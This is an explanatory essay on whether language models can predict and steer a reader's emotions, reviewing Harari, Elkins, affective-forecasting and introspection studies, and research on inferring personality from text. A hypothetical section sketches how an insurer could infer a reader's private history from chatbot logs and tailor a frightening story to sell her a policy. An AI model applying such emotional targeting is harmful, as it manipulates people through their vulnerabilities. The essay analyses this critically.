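# Can a Language Model Know a Reader Better Than the Reader Does? Predicting Emotional Response and Targeting It with Generated Text

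## The claim that a machine could know readers better than they know themselves

Emotional targeting means choosing or writing text to make a particular reader feel a particular emotion, usually to change what that reader thinks or does. Charities, advertisers and political campaigns have long tried something like it on whole audiences. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make it easy to write a separate text for each person. They have also renewed interest in an older idea, that a computer with enough data about someone could know that person's feelings better than the person does, and that the computer's owner could use this knowledge to influence them.

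The best-known person to make this claim is Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*. Katherine Elkins, a literary scholar at Kenyon College in the United States, reached a related warning by studying how novels affect their readers. Neither argument is based on a test in which a model and a reader both predict the reader's feelings. As usually stated, the claim is too vague to test this way, because "know" and "better" can each mean several things.

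### Harari and the book that reads its reader

Harari gave a short version of this claim in *Homo Deus*, a Carnegie Council talk from February 2017. He said that medieval Europeans looked to God for answers, and that humanists later taught people to consult their own feelings when voting, shopping and making moral judgments. He thought authority was now moving from people's feelings to whoever holds the data and computing power.

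Harari's example was buying a book. Amazon already recommended titles based on a customer's past likes and dislikes, and its Kindle recorded which pages a reader read slowly or quickly and where the reader gave up. With face recognition, he said, the device would also register laughter, tears and boredom. With sensors for blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity, Amazon would know the emotional effect of every sentence. By the end of *War and Peace*, the company would know the reader's personality type and which "emotional buttons" to press. He thought the sensors were probably five to ten years away, which means between 2022 and 2027. He closed by calling all of this a set of possibilities, not a forecast.

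The Kindle records only reactions that have already happened. A record that someone cried at the death of Prince Andrei is not yet a prediction that they will cry at a different death in a different book, and it is even further from an explanation of how to make them cry. In a sentence or two, Harari goes from recording reactions to causing them, and most of the experimental questions concern the steps in between.

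He also argued that people would hand over their decisions to an algorithm if it merely chose better than the average human, who chooses careers and spouses badly. His evidence was Google Maps, which drivers learned to obey after ignoring it and getting stuck in traffic. But drivers can check a predicted arrival time against the clock, and it is much harder to say how anyone would check a prediction about a marriage or a feeling.

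In the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari went further, arguing that emotions are biochemical processes, so a machine can diagnose anger as a doctor diagnoses flu. A man who insists he isn't angry might still register 6.8 on a ten-point scale. Harari also explained why an outsider would want such readings. People have different weaknesses, so a propagandist can show a fake story about a crime by immigrants to someone who already distrusts immigrants, and a fake story about far-right killers to a neighbour who thinks everyone opposed to immigration is a fascist.

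Harari shortens the whole argument to B × C × D = ahh, a formula that appears in Luckbox's *A Future Without Free Will*. It means that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans. Nobody could calculate with it, since none of the terms has a unit, but the multiplication implies that the ability falls to zero if any of the three is missing.

By 2026 Harari was putting much less weight on the biology. In a February interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that technology companies' algorithms used to compete for attention and now compete for intimacy, because a good friend can change a person's mind as almost nobody else can. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview by Jiménez Barca (2026) for the Spanish newspaper El País, he described a chatbot that uses weeks of conversation to learn its user's personality as well as opinions, and which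 emotional keys to press. Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari advirtió que la IA será cada vez más capaz* (2026) reports that he told The Economist in August that AI has a user's personal history, hours of daily contact, a sense of the user's sore points and a command of language, and that it may write better than Shakespeare.

Relying on conversation instead of sensors removes the need for new hardware and makes the claim easier to test, since a researcher can give a model someone's words and check what it predicts. It also weakens the original reason for expecting a machine to know people better than they know themselves. A blood-pressure cuff can register something its wearer hasn't noticed, whereas a chat log contains only what the user typed. A defender of Harari would answer that thousands of messages can also hold patterns their writer never noticed, which is plausible but needs to be tested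 by experiment.

### Elkins and fiction as an emotional technology

Since 2018, Elkins and her colleague Jon Chun have run novels through sentiment analysis software, which scores words or sentences as positive or negative. Smoothed over a whole book, the scores form a curve of highs and lows. They have found such curves in hundreds of novels, including nearly plotless ones by Virginia Woolf. In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, Elkins (2026) takes this finding as evidence that fiction is an emotional technology, able to move people in ways few other media can.

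The first part of Elkins's warning is that models should get better at predicting human behaviour if they learn from novels, which follow a private feeling through to an action and its social consequences, and show characters finding out that they had misjudged one another. The second is that a system that had mastered storytelling could change beliefs and even identities with stories tailored to each reader, and readers might no longer be able to tell entertainment from an influence operation. She grants that the same understanding could help people avoid errors and misunderstand each other less.

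All of this depends on models writing fiction well, and Elkins thinks they still write it badly. They struggle with plots that surprise and then seem inevitable, details that matter only in hindsight, and emotion that builds at every scale from the word to the whole book. She calls the resulting flatness an inadvertent safeguard, but it may not last. Her main examples are a largely AI-generated novel from 2023 and a batch of stories by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. These are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

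A bigger gap lies between the two halves of her warning. A model learns from novels how people tend to feel. Ten thousand novels may contain a great deal about daughters who have lost their fathers without containing anything about the daughter who is reading now. To personalize a story for her, the system also needs facts about her, which have to come from the kind of data that worries Harari.

### What a language model does with facts about a person

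A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

Elkins illustrates the probabilities with the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the". "Mat" is a likely ending and "dragon" an unlikely one, so "dragon" carries more information. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the information in an event of probability p as −log₂ p bits. If a model assigns "mat" a probability of 1/2 and "dragon" 1/1024, "mat" carries one bit and "dragon" carries ten. Earlier text changes these probabilities, so "dragon" becomes far more likely if a page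 of fantasy precedes the sentence.

A user or a company can put facts about a person into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Some chatbots store notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later prompts. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. Elkins and Chun fine-tuned the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the works of single authors and got short passages in distinctive authorial voices. Imitating how someone writes is a different task from predicting how they will react to someone else's writing.

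A reader model is the information a system stores or infers about one reader and uses to predict that reader's reactions. Researchers often give a language model this information as a persona, which is a description of a person made up of demographic facts, survey answers or an interview transcript, with an instruction to answer as that person would. In tailoring, also called personalization, the language model changes a text to fit facts about its recipient.

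Predicting how people respond in general is much easier than predicting how one person will respond, and it is easy to mistake success at the first for success at the second. Suppose a few hundred people rate three scenes for sadness from 0 to 10. The death of a dog averages 8, a birthday party 2, and a quarrel over a household debt 5. A program that outputs these averages for every reader will look perceptive, because most readers find the dog's death sadder than the party.

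Suppose a reader named Ines scores the scenes 7, 1 and 9. On many other scenes, she tends to score a point below average. A program that has learned this habit will predict 7, 1 and 4, so it will be exactly right about the first two scenes and five points too low on the debt scene. Ines scores that scene higher than other people with her scoring habits because her father lost the family house to a lender.

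Even then, part of the five points may be chance. Ines might give the quarrel a 7 if she scored it again next month in a different mood. No system can be expected to predict a passing mood, only the part of her reaction that would recur on a second reading.

### Better than whom?

In China Daily's *In a tech world*, Harari says that computers will have no emotions of their own but will be able to analyze and manipulate human emotions "better than anyone". "Anyone" covers at least four comparisons, and a model could come out ahead in some and behind in others.

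Before Ines reads a story, she writes down how sad she expects it to make her, and the model makes its own forecast. She then reads the story and reports how sad she was. The model does better if, over many stories and many readers, its forecasts are closer to the reports than the readers' own forecasts are. This would show only that the model predicts readers' future feelings better than they do, because the test treats each reader's report as the correct account of what she felt. Harari's angry man requires a stronger result, in which the machine is right about a present feeling and the man is wrong. To show that, somebody would have to tie the machine's reading to a sign of anger other than the man's word, such as what he does in the next ten minutes. A racing heart wouldn't be enough, since fear and excitement produce one too.

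Harari later describes the chatbot as a confidant, so the natural comparison is with friends and family. The model does better if its predictions about Ines are more accurate than her sister's. A fair test has to state what information each had, such as thirty years of acquaintance for the sister and five weeks of messages for the model.

The average reader's response is probably the most important baseline. The model beats it if its forecasts for individual readers, made with their personal data, have smaller errors than a forecast that gives everybody the mean. Researchers can also give the model a stranger's profile in place of Ines's. If its forecasts for her are just as accurate, her profile contributed nothing. Without this comparison, the other results are hard to interpret. A model might predict Ines's responses better than she and her sister do simply because it has a better grasp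 of how people usually respond, without knowing anything about her.

Comparing the model with a human writer tests its skill at writing. Readers see stories by both without being told who wrote which, and the model wins if its stories produce more of the intended emotion. The choice of writer matters a good deal, since outdoing a hurried copywriter is much easier than outdoing Shakespeare. If the model's stories are tailored to a reader, the writer should get the same notes about that reader. A language model could win this contest with one story for everybody and no model of the reader.

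### From a reader to a story in four steps

Suppose a life-insurance company wants Ines to dread leaving her young son in debt, and to buy a policy. It plans to send her an 800-word story about a woman who clears out her dead father's kitchen and finds a drawer of unopened bills. To achieve this effect deliberately, its system has to infer, predict, write and adjust.

It first *infers* from a year of Ines's chatbot conversations that she has a son, that her father died owing money, and that she changes the subject when money comes up. The last inference is a guess from a pattern and could be wrong.

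Next the model has to *predict* how Ines would react to particular scenes. It compares a hospital bed, a funeral and the drawer of bills, and forecasts that the drawer will frighten her most. The forecast can be wrong even if the model has the facts of her past right, because two people with the same loss can react in opposite ways. Ines may find the scene manipulative and stop reading.

The model must then write the story. A drawer of bills might be the right choice and still fail to move the reader if the writing is poor. Elkins similarly says that recent models have become much better at detecting emotional arcs in existing stories, but she regards generating one as a separate problem.

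Finally, it *adjusts* the text. Suppose Ines spends forty seconds on the lender's letter and then stops reading. She may have been upset or bored, or her phone may have rung, and each explanation calls for a different second version of the letter. Harari's cameras and sensors were meant to distinguish these cases. A system that records only the pause can't distinguish them, so its choice of a second version is a guess.

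Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. If each of the four steps worked 80 percent of the time, given that the one before it had worked, the whole chain would work about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Even if the story did fill Ines with dread, she might finish it in tears and phone her sister instead of buying insurance.

The later steps also depend less on the early ones than the chain suggests, because a sender can sometimes skip the early ones. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harari says that social media recommendation algorithms were given one simple goal, to increase engagement, and that trial and error on billions of people showed that hatred, fear and greed served it well. In his account, this required no profile of any single user. The insurer could likewise send ten versions of the drawer story to a million people and keep whichever one sold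 the most policies, without learning that Ines had a father.

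## How well people predict and explain their own reactions

Ines could misread what she feels on the last page of the drawer story, misjudge beforehand how strongly she will feel it, or afterwards attribute the feeling to the wrong sentence. A model that does better than her at one of these may not do better at the others. The evidence that people make mistakes is much stronger for predictions and explanations of their feelings than for reports of what they feel now.

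### Knowing a present feeling

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the best-known critique of self-knowledge, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. But they granted that people know their current sensations, their past and what they are paying attention to, and know more than an observer does about their own emotions, opinions and plans.

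They also gathered cases in which people's reports seem not to match their feelings. In a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up when the word "shock" appeared, just before a real electric shock, but stayed steady for pictures of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds and knew they weren't heartbeats. But when asked, they didn't report being less afraid.

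Harari's example of the angry man would need a conflict like this, but the boa example doesn't show which sign to believe. Someone can be as frightened as before and still take two more steps because they have decided the fear is bearable. Most research on forecasting avoids the problem by treating what people report feeling at the time as correct. By that standard, a model can't know a reader's present feelings better than the reader does.

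### Forecasting a feeling

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own emotional reaction an affective forecast. In *Affective forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) write that the most common error is the impact bias, in which people expect to react more intensely, and for longer, than they do. People overestimate how miserable they will be after failing a test or losing a promotion, and how happy they will be after winning a prize or getting revenge.

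Wilson and Gilbert give two causes. One is focalism, or thinking about the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. A student who imagines failing an exam pictures the grade but not dinner, a friend's phone call or the football that evening. The other is that people make sense of events faster than they expect, which speeds their recovery, especially from bad events. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe some support for the second cause. Exercises that drew people's attention to adaptation reduced the bias in their forecasts about living with poor health.

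People can also underestimate their future feelings. Wilson and Gilbert note that shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, because it is hard to imagine a craving on a full stomach.

It is less clear how much of this applies to reading. *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit that studies wellbeing, separates errors about how intense a feeling will be from errors about how long it will last. Errors about duration matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to take a job in another city, but they hardly arise when Ines predicts how sad she will be on the last page of an 800-word story. How well she predicts her reactions to stories therefore depends mostly on how well she judges intensity.

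Psychologists disagree about how accurately people predict the intensity of their feelings. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the apparent error came from how researchers had asked their questions. Before an election, a researcher might ask a woman how she will feel if her candidate loses, then afterwards ask how she feels in general, without mentioning the election. She takes the first question to be about the loss, but her second answer also reflects the rest of her life. Levine's group asked about an election and an exam grade, and found that people predicted intensity accurately when both questions were about their feelings toward the event. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this in a 2013 reply, *The impact bias is alive and well*.

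The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Forgetting about lunch is a mistake if a reader is predicting how happy she will be next Tuesday, but not if she is predicting how sad a scene will make her. A contest between a reader and a model should therefore use the same question before and after reading, such as "How sad does this scene make you?" If the second question is "How sad are you now?", the reader may lose for reasons unrelated to how well she knows herself.

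### When one stranger's rating is better than imagination

To avoid relying on faulty imagination, Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson (2009) had people forecast their feelings from the report of someone who had already had the same experience. They called this method surrogation.

In the first experiment, 33 female undergraduates each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Twenty-five of them were forecasters, who predicted on a 100-point scale how much they would enjoy the date. Before predicting, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile, with details such as his height, hometown and favourite film. The others saw only the enjoyment rating that another woman had given her own date with him. Each forecaster then received the information she had missed, so that they all went into the date knowing the same things, as National Geographic's *To predict what will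 make you happy, ask a stranger* explains. Afterwards, she rated the date on the same scale.

The stranger's rating cut the forecasting error by 49 percent, Time (2009) reports. The women who used the profile mostly underestimated how much they would enjoy themselves. Despite the result, 84 percent of the women still thought a profile and photograph would give them a better forecast for a future date than a stranger's rating would.

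The second experiment used an unpleasant event. Eighty-eight students wrote a story and believed that a peer would use it to sort them into one of three personality types. All of them were assigned the worst type, whose members supposedly give up their beliefs for the sake of contentment. Before learning their result, some students read descriptions of the types, while others saw only how one earlier student had felt about being assigned the worst type. The second group predicted their own feelings with 63 percent less error.

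In both groups, the woman made the forecast herself. Her forecast improved when she saw a stranger's reaction to the man, because that reaction carried more information about the date than his photograph and favourite film did. The results don't show that strangers know people better than they know themselves, since the stranger had never met the forecaster and wasn't predicting anything about her.

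Some simple algebra gives the conditions under which this should happen. Suppose people's enjoyment of the same event varies around an average with variance σ², and one person's departure from the average has no connection with another's. Using one person's rating as the forecast for another brings in both departures, so the average squared error is 2σ². Using the average of many people's ratings brings in only one departure, and the error falls to σ². Now suppose someone's forecasts for herself are too high by b points on average, and scatter around that with variance s². Her average squared error is b² + s². The stranger's rating does better whenever

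2σ² < b² + s².

If σ = 10, b = 15 and s = 5 on a 100-point scale, the average squared error is 250 for the self-forecast, 200 for the stranger's rating and 100 for the average of many ratings. These numbers are invented, but they show that a forecast containing no information about a person can easily be more accurate than her own. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009) quotes Gilbert's group describing the same condition: surrogation is more accurate when people differ little and imagine their reactions badly, and less accurate when the opposite is true. The group added that nobody knows which situation is more typical of everyday life.

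A language model trained on many reviews and diaries should be able to approximate the average reaction, making it a better guide than one stranger. Without knowing anything about Ines, it could predict her reaction to the dog's death better than she can. It probably couldn't do so for the quarrel over debt, because there she can draw on memories of her father.

The 2009 numbers call for some caution. The study had only 25 forecasters, and every woman saw the stranger's rating before her date. A high rating might have made her like the man more, which would have made the ratings look more predictive than they were. Giving both groups the same information keeps them comparable but doesn't remove this possible bias.

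The profile was also a poor basis for a forecast, about as useful as the blurb on the back of a novel. The model had the full text and a good idea of the average response, so readers were at a disadvantage unrelated to self-knowledge. A reader who knew how other people scored the story and could adjust that score for her own history would be harder to beat.

### Explaining a feeling

In one experiment in their 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson had 152 psychology students read a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. Some students read it as Updike wrote it. For others, the researchers cut a graphic description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both.

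The students rated the emotional impact of what they had read on a seven-point scale. Then they looked at the two descriptions and said how each had affected their reaction, or would have affected it if it had been cut from their version. Cutting the descriptions had no detectable effect on the ratings, whose averages differed by less than a tenth of a point. Yet 86 percent of the students who had read the description of the crib said it had increased the impact.

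Students who hadn't read the descriptions predicted almost exactly the effects that the other students reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common-sense theory, that details about a baby make its death more upsetting, even though the students who had read the full text felt as though they were examining their own reactions.

The design compares group averages, so it can't show that any particular student was wrong. If the description of the crib made the scene more moving for some students and distracted others, the average could stay the same even though some of the reports were true. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that students may have guessed that the researchers expected an effect.

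People can miss a real cause of their reactions as easily as they invent a false one. When shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings, they picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when an interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's explanations are sometimes right. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced them. For judgments of intelligence, their explanations had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match. For how much they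 liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Other people, who saw only one-line descriptions of the details, were about as accurate as the women on every judgment, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore set a strict rule that an explanation counts as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess based on a general description. This is also a good rule for judging a model's explanation of why Ines cried.

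Critics replied that the 1977 paper never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the studies behind it used unsuitable statistics. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data found that the women did have some access to what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that private knowledge sometimes gives a person an advantage. For instance, a man may know that he hates being slapped on the back by strangers, and so explain his irritation better than an observer could. They thought such cases were rare, but they are central to emotional targeting. The drawer of bills is supposed to upset Ines because of something peculiar to her history, and she quite likely knows why it does.

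### Choice blindness and the case for careful introspection

Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University used a card trick to catch people giving false explanations (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter secretly handed the person the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

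People noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time. Adding those they mentioned in a later interview brought the total to no more than 26 percent. In some explanations, people praised features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been the reason for their choice. A few explanations fitted only the face they had chosen. One person, for example, mentioned a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices.

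Hall (2010) found the same effect, known as choice blindness, with tastes and smells. People noticed at most a third of the switches overall, and at most half even when the two options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

This is stronger evidence than the Updike experiment because particular people gave reasons that can't be true. It doesn't show that their reasons for real choices are equally false, which Johansson and colleagues suggest only as a radical reading of their results. The stakes were also low, since few people have much reason to remember which of two strangers they found prettier. It would presumably be harder to convince Ines that she had laughed at the drawer of bills.

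Nisbett and Wilson had already suggested that people might explain their judgments better if they were interrupted in the middle of one or coached in how to observe it. Their own studies did neither, relying on ordinary questions asked seconds or minutes after the event. Defenders of introspection favour methods closer to those conditions, such as having people say their thoughts aloud while they work on a problem instead of explaining themselves at the end.

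In 2013 Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph trick, but had an interviewer guide some people through a detailed description of their choice. Those people detected 80 percent of the swaps. So choice blindness depends a good deal on how people attend to a choice and how someone questions them about it. But people who remember which face they chose, and what they noticed about it, may still not know what caused the choice.

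A reader who marks her feelings as she reads a story can therefore provide good evidence of what she felt and when. To find out which sentence caused a feeling, a researcher does better to remove a sentence and see what changes, ideally with many readers, than to ask her. A company that tests different versions of a story can find causes that none of its readers could name.

### What friends know that the person doesn't

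A reader's friends may also describe some of her traits better than she does. In *Who Knows What About a Person*, Vazire (2010) proposed that the better judge depends on the trait. She predicted that people would judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as a tendency to worry, while others would be more accurate on traits that matter to a person's self-esteem, such as intelligence.

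Simine Vazire tested how well people judge their own traits compared with how well others judge them. She had 165 volunteers rate themselves and one another on 40 traits. To check the ratings, she gave the volunteers an intelligence test, watched who took charge in a group discussion without a leader, and filmed them giving a two-minute speech about their own bodies to stern-faced experimenters. People rated their own anxiety more accurately than their friends did, but their friends were more accurate about their intelligence and creativity. Strangers judged how outgoing a person was as well as anyone did. Vazire estimates in Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) that, on average, the people closest to someone know that person about as well as the person does, though they know different things.

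In her account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire says that some people overrated their own intelligence and looks and others underrated them, so self-ratings had almost no relation to reality. Vanity therefore doesn't fully explain the errors. Friends' ratings were often more flattering than people's own, but friends still rated the smarter people higher. *Believing in one's abilities* summarises later studies of abilities that found a similar division. Friends and peers often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, while people knew more than others about their own skill at understanding themselves and dealing with other people.

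Vazire's result on anxiety supports the reader's self-knowledge, because Vazire checked self-ratings against behaviour, not just against what people said about themselves. Ines is a poorer judge of her intelligence than of her anxiety, so a computer that infers personality from her writing would be much more impressive if it rated her anxiety more accurately than she does than if it did the same for her intelligence. The anxiety rating would also be more useful to an insurer that wants to frighten her.

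## Inferring personality from what people write

An insurer can't make Ines take a personality test, but it may be able to infer her traits from her messages. Psychologists have tested such inferences for more than a decade, first using people's clicks on Facebook and more recently using language models to analyze what people write or say.

### Trait scores and correlations

Most of this research uses the Big Five, the set of personality traits that psychologists accept most widely. Openness is curiosity about ideas, art and new experiences. Conscientiousness is being organized and reliable, extraversion is being sociable and energetic, and agreeableness is being trusting and considerate. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and get upset. People score higher or lower on each trait instead of belonging to a type. Their scores come from a questionnaire, in which they rate how well statements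 such as "gets nervous easily" describe them. The system has to predict the writer's questionnaire scores from the text alone.

Researchers compare the two lists of scores with a correlation, r. They first convert each score into z, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average of its own list. Then

r = the average, over all people, of z(system) × z(self-report).

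The correlation, r, between the system's scores and the questionnaire scores is 1 if they have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. For scores with a bell-shaped distribution, an r of 0.5 means that the system will rank two random people in the same order as their questionnaire scores about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An error that is the same for everybody doesn't affect the correlation, so a system that rated every writer two points too anxious could still reach an r of 1.

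### Facebook Likes against friends

The best-known comparison with human judges is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). Its 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook Likes, the pages and topics they had clicked to endorse. The researchers used these data to work out which Likes went with which scores, such as Salvador Dalí and meditation with high openness. The computer's predictions correlated 0.56 with people's self-reports, while ratings by their Facebook friends correlated 0.49.

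The program's accuracy grew with the number of Likes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, it needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227.

The gap between 0.56 and 0.49 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the computer would rank two random people correctly about 69 percent of the time and the friend about 66 percent. Most of the uncertainty about a particular person also remains with either method. If guessing the average score for everyone gives a typical error of 10 points, friends' ratings, put on the right scale, would reduce it to 8.7 points, and the Likes would reduce it to 8.3.

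The comparison also favoured the computer. The researchers had fitted its predictions to thousands of questionnaires, whereas the friends just gave their opinions. The friends used a form with only ten items for all five traits, and short forms give noisier scores, which lowers correlations. If noise made up 23 percent of the variation in friends' ratings, removing it would raise their correlation from 0.49 to 0.56 (0.49/√0.77), and the gap would disappear. But the researchers found that these friends did about as well as the friends and relatives in decades of earlier studies, so they weren't unusually poor judges.

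### Seven language models and a few minutes of talk

To build the Likes program, researchers needed a huge set of people whose scores they already knew. With a language model, a researcher can paste someone's words into a prompt and ask for a rating. Psychologists call this zero-shot scoring because the prompt contains no examples of texts with their correct scores. In an early test, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's self-reports and the ratings GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave based on their Facebook status updates. On several traits, the errors were smaller for women and younger people.

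*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reported stronger results. More than 160 people, in two groups, either recorded whatever was passing through their minds or kept daily video diaries. Seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, scored the transcripts on the Big Five. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as established methods do, or better, including ratings by other people and purpose-built machine-learning programs. The average of the seven models' scores agreed best, presumably because averaging cancels some of the errors peculiar to each model.

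The scores were also related to people's daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and to whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment.

A follow-up with the diary group shows how little text this takes. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, had 108 adults talk for about a minute a day about the day's most significant event, including how they behaved and felt. Participants averaged 15 entries of 120 words each, so each model had about 1,800 words per person. The researchers prompted each model to respond as if it were the participant and to rate signs of psychological problems from 0 to 100.

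Averaged over six models and five kinds of problem, the correlation between the ratings and self-reports was 0.42 for differences between people, but only 0.28 for one person's day-to-day changes. The second number matters more to anyone who wants to reach Ines on an evening when she feels bad.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since the researchers had asked people to describe their feelings. Someone who spends her minute on how she dreaded a phone call has more or less told the model that she is anxious. Other inferences look subtler. Asked to justify its ratings, ChatGPT-5 cited one person's lack of apprehension about moving house as evidence of low negative emotion. But Ringwald and colleagues warn that such justifications come after the fact and may not reflect how the model produced the rating. Nisbett and Wilson raised much the same problem about people.

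The diaries also left things out. Self-reports of antagonism, which includes aggression towards other people, captured more impulsive and immoral tendencies than the models' ratings did. The researchers suggest that people admit to such behaviour when asked but don't bring it up when describing their day. A system that learns about Ines only from her messages has the same difficulty detecting anything she avoids mentioning.

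In *Say what's on your mind*, Wright and colleagues compared their models with published figures for how well other people's ratings of someone's personality agree with that person's self-ratings. They didn't ask the participants' own friends to rate them. The University of Michigan's press release on the study said that AI can predict personality as accurately as the people closest to someone, or even more accurately, but acknowledged further down that the study hadn't tested AI against friends or family.

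Published figures are only a rough benchmark because they vary considerably between groups and traits. In *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, the average agreement between people and someone who knew them ranged from 0.32 in a German sample to 0.47 in an Estonian one. For assertiveness alone, it averaged 0.56. A model with a correlation of 0.42 would therefore score above the acquaintances in the German sample but below those in the Estonian one.

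### Studies that found much less

Other researchers have used the same basic method with poor results. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three models infer personality from interviews in which American adults described recent emotional and social experiences. Among 518 people with complete questionnaires, no correlation between the models' scores and self-reports exceeded 0.27, and many were close to zero. Yet one of the models gave very similar scores when run several times on the same interviews.

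Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch between consistency and accuracy. They gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. The models' combined scores correlated with self-reports at 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the trait, while the two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83. Models trained on similar text may share a stereotype of what an extravert posts, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right about anyone.

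Stronger models may do better, but a newer one still did poorly on the interviews. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, tried GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, on the same 518 people and got correlations between −0.09 and 0.16. They suggest that free-form diaries may reveal more about personality than answers to an interviewer's set questions. Their questionnaire was also very short, which made its scores rather noisy, but noise can't fully explain the low correlations. Openness had the least reliable scores, with a reliability of 0.43. A perfect measure of the underlying trait should still have correlated with those scores at about √0.43, or 0.66, but GPT-5 mini's correlation was slightly below zero.

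Training made a large difference. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on four fifths of the interviews, paired with the speakers' scores, and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation rose to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness but stayed negative for openness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* shows a similar pattern, in which agreement rose as researchers customized the model and was lowest with zero-shot scoring.

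The high correlations may overstate how much the fine-tuned model learned about individuals. The interviews came from five studies, which covered firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. If the groups differed in their average scores, a model could do well by recognizing that someone was a firefighter and predicting the firefighters' average. Testing the model within each group would show how well it predicts differences between individual firefighters, for example.

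Some writers also state their personality type outright. Dolan (2025), in *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem, study finds*, describes an experiment in which Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on posts from a forum for fans of the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types with labels such as INTJ. The models seemed accurate largely because the writers often named their own types. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers masked the labels.

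The same models did find real signals in a collection of student essays with Big Five scores. For example, the word "hate" indicated agreeableness in sentences such as one where a student hated that their parents had to put up money for them.

If a system detects Ines's anxiety by finding the sentence "I'm a terrible worrier" in her writing, it has found only what she already knew. Detecting her anxiety from subtle cues would be stronger evidence that a machine could know her better than she knows herself. An insurer has no reason to care which of these its system did.

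A chatbot can also ask for information it lacks. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked questions such as how they had handled a recent mistake and followed up on the answers. A separate model scored the transcripts, and its scores had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with those from a 50-item questionnaire. The sample is tiny, but the setting is closer to Harari's attentive chatbot than old Facebook posts are.

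### The criterion problem

All of these correlations treat the person's own questionnaire as the correct answer, so a model cannot beat the person here, just as it cannot on reports of present feelings. If Ines believes she is calm and is wrong, a model that correctly rates her as anxious scores lower than one that repeats her mistake. This is the criterion problem. Matšenas and colleagues call such validation circular, and Zhu and colleagues likewise describe their scores as predictions of self-reports, not direct measurements of personality.

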